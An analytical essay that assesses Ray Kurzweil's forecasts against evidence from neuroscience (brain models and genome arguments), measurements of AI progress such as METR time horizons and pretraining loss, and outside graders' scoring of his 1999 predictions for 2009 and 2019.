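Kurzweil's claim about repetition depends on a calculation that he presented at a conference in 2010. A comment on Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010) quotes a press report of it:

1. The human genome has three billion base pairs. Each carries two bits, which makes six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes.
2. Much of the genome is repetitive, so software could compress it to about 50 million bytes. (In 2006 Kurzweil had given a range of 30 to 100 million.)
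3. About half of that describes the brain. This comes to 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code.

For comparison, a list of the brain's hundred trillion connections would need about five bytes per connection just to identify the neuron at the far end, or 500 trillion bytes in all. That is ten million times the size of the compressed genome. So Kurzweil has at least established that the genome can't specify the connections one by one and must instead supply general rules for growing a brain, with chance and experience determining the details.

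Myers replies that development adds information at every stage, as cells and proteins interact. He compares Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in a processor and concludes that the operating systems and games it runs must be simple. Kurzweil had limited his claim to the brain before it interacts with its environment, which partly protects him from this objection. But Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* objects that no such brain exists, because the visual cortex needs visual input to organize itself properly and the language areas need exposure to language.

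Myers is right that experience adds information but overstates how much development adds. Steps that follow fixed rules don't add information in the technical sense, because anyone with the starting point and the rules could reproduce the result. Interactions between proteins add information only where chance or outside input affects them. However, the rules include the chemistry of the cell, which Kurzweil's 50 million bytes don't cover. Kurzweil accepts that learning adds a great deal of information but answers that AI systems can learn too.

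A bigger problem for Kurzweil is that a short description can be very hard to discover. A ten-line program can print digits with no visible pattern, and someone who sees only the digits may never work out the program. Neuroscientists are in a similar position because they start with the finished brain. The genome of the worm C. elegans has about 100 million base pairs, or 25 million bytes uncompressed. That equals Kurzweil's figure for the design of the human brain, yet the worm's 302 neurons are still not easy to understand.

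Kurzweil says he brought up the genome only to answer people who thought that matching the brain would take trillions of lines of code, not as a way to reverse engineer it. That is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't show how long the reverse engineering will take. Myers complains that Kurzweil never says how much researchers know now or how much they still need to learn.

### Testing neuroscience on a known chip

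Neuroscientists can't check whether their methods explain a brain correctly, because nobody knows the correct explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by testing the methods on the MOS 6502, a processor whose workings are known. The Apple I used this chip, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Kording is also one of the two neuroscientists who measured the growth in neural recordings.

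Other researchers had already photographed the chip, mapped the connections of its 3,510 transistors and written an exact simulation. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as the chip's "behaviors". They could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with neurons. They then applied standard methods from brain research to the simulated chip.

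| Method | What they did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring analysis | Grouped transistors by their connections | Several "types", although the transistors are physically all of one type |
| Lesions | Jammed one transistor at a time | 1,560 stopped every game, 186 stopped only one game, and 1,565 made no difference |
| Tuning | Compared each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong matches for a few transistors that don't directly control brightness |
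| Correlations | Looked for transistors that switch together | Weak links between pairs but strong patterns across groups, as in brains |
| Regional activity | Averaged the switching in each area | Rhythms resembling brain waves, which were only by-products |
| Granger causality | Checked whether one area's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences, but some obvious ones missing |
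| Whole-chip recording | Reduced all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal |

An electrical engineering student can explain the 6502 at several levels. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in small stores called registers, and repeats. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the methods revealed this structure, and some results were misleading. The transistors that Donkey Kong happened to need do simple jobs, but someone who knew only the lesion data might conclude that they are special Donkey Kong transistors.

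The chip should have been easier to understand than a brain because it is small, it behaves the same way every time, and the data were complete. The experiment is therefore good evidence for Linden's claim that more data alone won't bring insight. But Jonas and Kording used fairly basic versions of the methods and watched only the first seconds of each game. They think the results would have been more meaningful if they could have made the chip do one kind of calculation at a time, or if they had known from theory that it contained adders and looked for them. They also tested the methods at only one point in time, so the experiment doesn't show how fast such methods improve.

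The chip also supports Hanson's view. Researchers used a complete wiring map and a known rule for how each transistor behaves to copy the chip well enough to run its games, without needing to know what an adder is.

### From wiring to working models

For neurons, researchers rarely have that rule. OpenWorm, a volunteer project building a digital worm since 2011, had to estimate many electrical properties from other species because so few measurements from worm cells exist. Its model can reproduce basic crawling. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, adds a body with 96 muscles and feedback from the surroundings, and it moves in a realistic zigzag. But it includes only 136 of the worm's neurons, and its builders could check the single-cell models against recordings for only five of those.

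The worm's wiring was also a poorer guide than people had hoped. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often traveled differently than the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond the synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, which are one class of these chemicals. Even two worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections.

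This looks like the complexity brake, even in one of the simplest nervous systems. But some of the delay may reflect a lack of effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and no large institute has ever focused on combining the worm's recordings, wiring and models.

Results from flies have been more encouraging. The whole-brain fly model that predicted feeding and grooming leaves out most of the biology, treating each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Its success suggests that wiring can explain much of these behaviors.

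Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, went further in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They built a network with the real connections among 64 cell types but didn't know how strongly each cell responds. So they trained the network to detect motion, as engineers train an AI system, and the training filled in the missing values. The simulated neurons' activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The researchers needed to know the circuit's purpose as well as its wiring, and Jonas and Kording thought that kind of theory would have helped with the chip.

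Others have used the fly's wiring to propose what a circuit does. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, inferred from connections that six cell types help the fly see shapes by responding to the orientation of edges. Experiments can test this prediction. Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024), in *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, did similar work on how flies navigate.

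These successes also give some support to Kurzweil's point about repetition. The fly's visual system repeats nearly the same circuit hundreds of times, once for each small patch of the visual field, so Lappalainen and colleagues could give every cell of one type the same properties. But Skepticblog warned in the genome dispute that orderly visual areas are the easiest part of the brain to reverse engineer. Nobody knows where to look for similar repetition in the areas that handle abstract thought.

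In vertebrates, the evidence comes from parts of the brain. One team mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of a single zebrafish larva and built a very simple model from their connections. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

In 2025, members of the MICrONS project published a model trained on activity in the visual cortex of several mice as they watched videos. After a little extra training on a new mouse, it could predict how that mouse's neurons would respond to kinds of images not included in the training, such as moving dots. They also used the model to study the cubic millimeter of mapped cortex and found that neurons with similar preferences connect more often than their positions alone would explain. This bears on the kind of question Koch said had gone unanswered since 1962. Linden could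 point out, though, that a much smaller experiment had found the same rule among neighboring neurons in 2011. The MICrONS data extended it to other layers and areas.

### What would count as understanding?

Linden and Kurzweil both treat understanding as growing at a certain rate, but neither says what to measure. Prediction is the easiest thing to measure. Zanichelli and colleagues describe neural networks that were trained on recordings from 284 worms and can predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. For the type of network that improved most steadily, each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. At that rate, forecasts nine times as long would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

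If the pattern holds, exponentially growing data would bring exponentially shrinking errors, and Linden would be wrong by this measure. But he would be unlikely to accept the measure, because a network can predict activity without anyone learning why it happens. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up.

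A stricter test of understanding is to predict what happens when an experimenter interferes with the brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the fly's wiring to choose such experiments. They would help build the effectome, a map of how strongly each neuron actually influences the others. The paper's analysis of the wiring suggests that the fly's brain activity largely divides into small, independent circuits. If experiments confirm this, researchers could study the circuits more or less separately, and complexity would slow progress less than Allen and Greaves fear.

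Another possible standard comes from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who thought you understand a system when you can fix a broken one. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retells Lazebnik's joke about how his colleagues would study a radio. They would collect a hundred radios, snip one transistor out of each and publish the effects on the sound, whereas an engineer would trace the circuit. Jonas and Kording suggest a version of Lazebnik's standard for the brain, in which researchers understand a region once they can replace it with an artificial part that does the same job.

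Even with an agreed test, whether progress looks exponential could depend on the choice of scale, as it does with chess ratings. If a model's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, it gains nine percentage points, but its error rate falls tenfold. If the error rate kept falling tenfold at regular intervals, progress would look exponential when measured by errors but would seem to slow when measured by accuracy. It would be better to choose the scale in advance and base it on something people want, such as the number of an animal's behaviors that a model can reproduce or the number of brain disorders that doctors can treat.

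Nobody has kept such a record long enough to tell linear progress from exponential. AI Impacts similarly criticized Allen's essay for describing slow progress without measuring it, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the field still lacks standard tests. ZAPBench, one of the first, scores models on how well they predict the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva. In an early attempt, also training a model on data from two other fish didn't improve its predictions. In autumn 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome, or wiring map, of the ZAPBench fish in about a year. Researchers could then measure directly how much a connectome improves their predictions.

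## Building AI without understanding the brain

Slow progress in neuroscience holds back AI only if AI depends on neuroscience, and Allen and Greaves thought it largely did. AI Impacts outlines the three routes they saw to the software for human-level AI:

- Understand the brain scientifically. This would take a massive acceleration of brain science, and they saw no sign of one.
- Duplicate a brain. Even with good scans, researchers would need to know how the parts behave, and they knew little about that.
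- Create something equivalent to a brain from scratch. AI research seemed far from this, didn't appear to be improving exponentially, and faced the same complexity brake.

They judged all three routes too slow to succeed by 2045. Kurzweil expected brain science to move much faster, but he too saw the brain as the best source for the software. In 2001 he wrote of "biologically inspired" processes that would come from reverse engineering biological brains. Both sides therefore expected the pace of AI to depend heavily on neuroscience. Instead, AI advanced by the third route, with little help from neuroscience.

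### What deep learning took from the brain

Nearly all of today's leading AI uses deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks made of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on an output. The design loosely imitates neurons joined by synapses, an idea that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts put into mathematical form in 1943. Hubel and Wiesel later found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges in one small patch of the visual field, and in 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a pattern-recognizing network on a similar plan. Networks of this kind transformed image recognition in the 2010s.

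Most of the rest came from mathematics and engineering. Networks learn by backpropagation, in which a program compares the network's output with the right answer, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Nobody has shown that brains learn this way. In 2017, Google researchers working on translation designed the transformer, which current language models are built on, because they wanted a network that would train quickly on chips that do many calculations at once. These models learn from trillions of words, more than a person could read in hundreds of lifetimes.

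The ideas AI borrowed from neuroscience were decades old by 2001, so AI needed none of the brain scans that Kurzweil was counting on. Neuroscientists now borrow from AI as well. For example, the team that modeled the fly's motion vision trained a network to fill in missing values.

Allen and Greaves assumed that programmers would have to understand thinking before they could write software that thinks. In deep learning, engineers instead write a training program, which finds weights that work. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that today's many AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on "a very large corpus of data". He calls this training simpler but less interpretable than designing each ability. Engineers avoided the complexity brake because they can build a capable system this way without being able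 to explain how it works.

The third route wasn't entirely from scratch, because human brains produced most of the training text. A language model learns a lot about how people reason by imitating what they write, without anyone examining a brain. But this is very different from the second route, which meant copying the brain's parts.

Later improvements owed little to neuroscience either. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models with different combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. The leading companies use tens of millions of times as much computing, so the proportions may differ for their models.

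### Measuring AI in hours of human work

The best-known evidence that AI improves exponentially is the time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI model completes with a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results.
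2. The AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

If t is the time a person takes, h is the model's horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, then:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

With β at 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since a model that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person.

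*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the original set of 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
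|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Later starting dates give shorter doubling times, as they would in Kurzweil's double exponential. But the last row covers only about two years, and just changing the tasks cut its doubling time by almost a fifth. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's estimates, nonetheless treats the speedup as confirmed and puts recent growth at about tenfold a year.

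The next table gives METR's estimates for individual models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra wrote after joining METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
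| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

Extending these figures gives very different dates under the linear and exponential views. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the longest horizon rose from one hour to about twelve. If it kept gaining 11 hours a year, it would take about 180 years to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. It would get there in early 2030 if it doubled every 196 days, or in late 2027 if it doubled every 89 days.

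Those dates depend much more on whether the doubling continues than on the wide error range for Opus 4.6. If its true horizon is 5.3 hours, the 2030 date moves about eight months later, and if it is 66 hours, about 16 months earlier.

METR has found it increasingly hard to measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. Its January 2026 set had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the times for the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),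 some abilities were still improving exponentially.

### Does the curve bend?

The time horizon depends on human completion times, which are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if METR's human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

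Doubling the horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models moved through this easier range between early 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speedup since 2023 may come from measuring ability by task length. That doesn't explain the growth over the following year, when the horizon went from one hour to twelve, doubling about every 100 days.

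Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) challenge the exponential view more directly in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, after which growth slows, was June 6, 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was less than a tenth of the exponential's. But this comparison favors the S-curve, because they fitted it to minimize that error, whereas METR fits its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons.

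Newer models provide a better test. This kind of S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's old estimates for o3 and GPT-5, which came out on either side of that date, were 94 and 138 minutes, so the ceiling should be around four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the same month that Ge and colleagues posted their preprint. The newer tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, which explains only part of the threefold gap.

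Ge and colleagues also tried a model that multiplies two S-curves. One represents the basic language model, with an inflection point in November 2024. The other represents reasoning, in which a language model works through a problem in writing before it answers, with an inflection point projected for June 2026. The combined curve and METR's exponential make similar projections until about July 2026. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

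They have a good case on that point, because a series of S-curves can look exponential as long as new ones keep arriving. Kurzweil says the same about successive methods in computing, but he expects the next method to arrive in time, while Ge and colleagues say nothing guarantees it. METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in early data can give the fitted curve a very different ceiling. Modis's population forecasts had the same problem.

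### The same models in different units

Even with perfect data, whether AI progress is exponential depends on the unit we choose. If a model's time horizon roughly quadruples every year and an index adds ten points for each quadrupling, the horizon grows exponentially while the index grows linearly. The last column applies METR's formula, with β set to 1, to tasks that take people one hour.

| Year | Time horizon | Index | Success on one-hour tasks |
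|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes | 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 15 minutes | 10 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 hour | 20 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 hours | 30 | 80% |
| 4 | 16 hours | 40 | 94% |
| 5 | 64 hours | 50 | 98% |

The horizon grows exponentially, the index linearly and the success rate in an S-curve, yet all three describe the same models.

Real measurements differ in much the same way. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, somewhat as an IQ test combines different kinds of questions. The writer nostalgebraist points out in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the leading models' scores rose along a roughly straight line until mid-to-late 2024, and have since followed another about twice as steep. Scores on a single benchmark such as CORE-Bench, by contrast, rose quickly until they were close to the maximum.

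A person who says AI progress is linear and one who says it is exponential may both be right about the same models if they use different units. Converting smoothly from one unit to another can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't create a sudden change in slope. If the slope abruptly doubles in one unit, it also doubles at that moment in the other. An abrupt increase in slope is therefore better evidence of acceleration than the overall shape of a curve.

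Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for such breaks in four measures. The ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematical ability all began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, followed one straight line throughout. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on these conditions.

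According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup could therefore have come from adopting the same change in training methods later, rather than from AI accelerating its own development.

### Scaling laws and the break of 2026

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. Developers track pretraining by its loss, also called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Averaging this over every token (a word or piece of a word) gives the loss.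 A probability of 50% gives 0.69, 90% gives 0.11 and certainty gives zero, so a lower loss is better.

Scaling laws describe how loss falls as developers use more data, larger models and more computing. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that loss is roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing used in training, if the model and data grow to match. Ten times as much computing cuts the loss by about 11%, so a loss of 3 falls to 2.67 with 10 times the computing, 2.38 with 100 times and 2.12 with 1,000 times. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by slightly less than the one before, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing.

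This fits Chollet's description of exponential inputs producing roughly linear results. If computing grows at a steady exponential rate and nothing else changes, loss should fall more and more slowly. Even so, a modest fall in loss can take a model from failing at a task to doing it reliably.

In November 2026, Pachocki of OpenAI published results that broke this pattern. They gave the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

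That acceleration is striking, but it may be a one-time recovery. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. If so, the steep line makes up for the earlier flat one and won't continue for long. One test is whether other companies' losses show a similar break. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published his company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time.

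*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other doubts. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and the figures may not correct for that. The sample of code was also small. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful, because it measures only pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 had a capability score of 149 to GPT-4o's 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over most of the same period, the time horizon rose from minutes to hours. At the end of 2025, progress seemed to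 have nearly stopped if judged only by loss, even though time horizons were growing faster than before.

In 2026 the two kinds of measure diverged again, this time in the other direction. Loss broke sharply from its trend but the ECI didn't, so they can't simply be the same quantity in different units. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss scores a model one token at a time, whereas a long task can take many thousands.

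### Proofs and everyday work

The level AI has reached is easier to judge than its growth rate. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's AI model Claude. Nobody first had to work out how a mathematician's brain finds a proof. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day.

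Mathematics suits today's training methods because a computer can check the answer. AI does worse where success depends on judgment. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in programming, work can pass automatic tests without being good enough to use. METR's *Notes* describes a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

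Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam tries to quantify the gap between benchmarks and everyday work. He uses the ECI to extend METR's trend, which gives the leading models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on September 1, 2026. By his calculation, that is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for work inside the company and 177 times Google's, so the real horizons would be about 12 and 9 minutes.

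Horizons on real work can be lower than on benchmarks and still grow exponentially. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, so if horizons on real work doubled every 196 days, they would trail the benchmarks by less than four years. Naam's more serious claim is that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than forecast. But four months is a short period, and some real requests may be impossible for anyone, which would make a model look less capable than it is.

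AI's effect on the economy is still small. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. The economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Productivity lags behind what AI can do because only a quarter of US businesses use it, according to the Census Bureau, but it does measure how much people benefit from the technology. At 2.1% a year, output per hour takes about 33 years to double.

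## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have fared

Kurzweil has made dated predictions about how technology will improve and how it will change people's lives, which can happen years later. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, describes computers, schools, medicine, wars and the economy in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil scored his predictions for 2009 at 86%, while two groups of outside graders scored them at 42% and 30%. A third group scored his predictions for 2019 at 24%.

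### The scores

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct" (likely to come true within a couple of years), 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups together make up 86%. An earlier self-assessment of the same book covered only 108 predictions, and according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he called 89 "entirely correct".

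As an independent check, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, found 63 paragraphs of predictions for 2009 and picked ten at random. Armstrong (2012), in *Kurzweil's predictions*, graded five as at least partly true and four as at least partly false, and couldn't classify the last. Assuming at the outset that any success rate was equally likely, he estimated a rate of about 54%, with at most a 1% chance that it was as high as Kurzweil's 86%. That chance was still at most 6% when he changed two doubtful grades in Kurzweil's favor.

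One person's grades for ten paragraphs are weak evidence, so Armstrong recruited volunteers on Reddit and on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He split the paragraphs into 172 statements, which the volunteers graded on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine of the eighteen people who signed up did the grading. Armstrong (2013) reports their results in *Assessing Kurzweil*, alongside those of a second group recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia. In 2020 he had 34 people grade 105 statements about 2019.

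| Graders | Year predicted | Number of grades | True or mostly true | Partial or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 531 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 204 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 3,078 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

The nine volunteers' figures are more reliable than Youtopia's, because each volunteer worked through the statements in a random order, while the Youtopia group chose which ones to grade. The 2019 test was also stricter. Armstrong had counted a 2009 prediction as true if it came true by the end of 2011, but *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* required predictions to be true in 2019. Some of the drop from 42% to 24% may come from this stricter rule.

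The graders of the 2019 predictions agreed moderately well. Scores ran from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and the standard deviation of each statement's scores averaged 0.97. It would have been 0 if everyone had agreed, 1.4 if the scores had been spread evenly, and 2 if half the graders had said "true" and half "false".

Individual graders can still differ a lot. When Armstrong posted his ten grades, one reader scored the same paragraphs at 40% and another at 10–20%. The second reader said he wanted every part of a prediction to be right, whereas Armstrong would call it weakly true if most of it was.

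### Why Kurzweil scored himself so much higher

Kurzweil's predictions are hard to grade partly because it is unclear what counts as one prediction. He wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that most local roads would still be conventional. The volunteers graded these as two statements and marked the first false and the second true. A forecaster can therefore raise his score by adding safe predictions to a bold one, even if the bold one fails.

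But most of the gap comes from how generously the graders read Kurzweil's words. For example, he predicted that people would create "the majority of text" by dictating to computers. He graded this partially correct because a dictation app had become popular on the iPhone in December 2009, though he admitted that most text was still created in other ways. Armstrong called it false because people still typed nearly everything and the software made more mistakes than human transcribers.

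Another prediction began "Cables are disappearing." Kurzweil marked it correct and pointed out that he hadn't said they would already be gone. Armstrong, whose office was full of cables, rated it weakly true. One of his readers rated it false because it also said that displays, printers and pointing devices would communicate wirelessly, and most still used wires.

Kurzweil also expected personal computers to be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". A critic he quotes had marked this prediction false, but Kurzweil counted it as correct because people clipped iPods to their blouses and a company sold jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. The critic has the better case, since few people would say that a phone in a jacket pocket is embedded in the jacket.

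Kurzweil occasionally graded his predictions more strictly than Armstrong did. For example, he had predicted that interfaces people could talk to would be everywhere, often with an animated character. He rated this only "partially correct", while Armstrong rated it "weakly true" because Apple's voice assistant Siri had reached the iPhone by the end of Armstrong's grace period.

*Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's account of his method, includes a useful rule for such cases, which is that a prediction counts only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. Kurzweil marked "most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting music players and cameras as portable computers. But someone who stopped making laptop keyboards in 1999 because of this prediction would have lost a lot of money by 2009.

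Kurzweil's main defense is that a prediction that comes true a few years late is still essentially correct, because his critics expect such things to take decades or centuries, or never to happen. That is fair when judging whether he or his critics have the better general picture. The defense is weaker when forecasts are meant to help an inventor time his products, which is why Kurzweil took up forecasting.

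The outside scores have weaknesses too. Volunteers may not have known about recent products, and Armstrong told them not to penalize trivial predictions. One reader suggested showing some volunteers the opposite of each prediction, to see whether people tend to agree with whatever they read. If they do, the percentages agreeing with a prediction and with its opposite would total more than 100%. Armstrong's published method doesn't include this check.

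### Which predictions failed, and how

Kurzweil did best on computing and networks. In a book he wrote in the 1980s, he predicted a worldwide information network in the 1990s and a computer that would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which happened in 1997. He predicted that by 2009 wireless internet access would be widespread and people would download music, books and films instead of buying physical copies. Apple's iTunes Store was the largest music seller in the United States by April 2008, although most albums Americans bought in 2009 were still CDs. He also correctly predicted that neural networks would be in wide use by 2019, which many AI researchers would have doubted in 1999.

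Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality did worst. In the 2019 test, the graders agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual reality or three-dimensional calls, and marked them all false. Kurzweil had expected that by 2019 people would be unable to tell whether someone was physically present or a projection, and that they could feel virtual objects convincingly. The statement that a human underclass would still exist scored best. The second-best statement, which was harder to foresee, was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, but databases would still record almost everything they did.

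Some of the failed predictions came true later, and others show little sign of doing so.

| Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Phones commonly translate speech | 2009 | Worked well about ten years later |
| Unmanned aircraft dominate warfare | 2009 | Drones became central to the war in Ukraine in the 2020s |
| People dictate most text | 2009 | Dictation became accurate, but typing is still common |
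| Intelligent roads guide cars | 2009 | Driverless cars arrived later and steer with their own sensors |
| Computers use carbon nanotube circuits | 2019 | Chips are still silicon |
| Virtual touch is fully convincing | 2019 | Not available |

Kurzweil disputes some of these. He argues that unmanned aircraft dominated the fighting in Afghanistan by 2010 and that phone translation apps were on sale in 2009. The apps were on sale, but he had predicted that people would commonly use them.

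A reader who had graded Kurzweil's earlier predictions and skimmed the ones for 2019 thought he had predicted software much better than hardware and biology. Speech recognition, translation and live captions arrived, though mostly late. This helps his case on AI, which is mainly a forecast about software.

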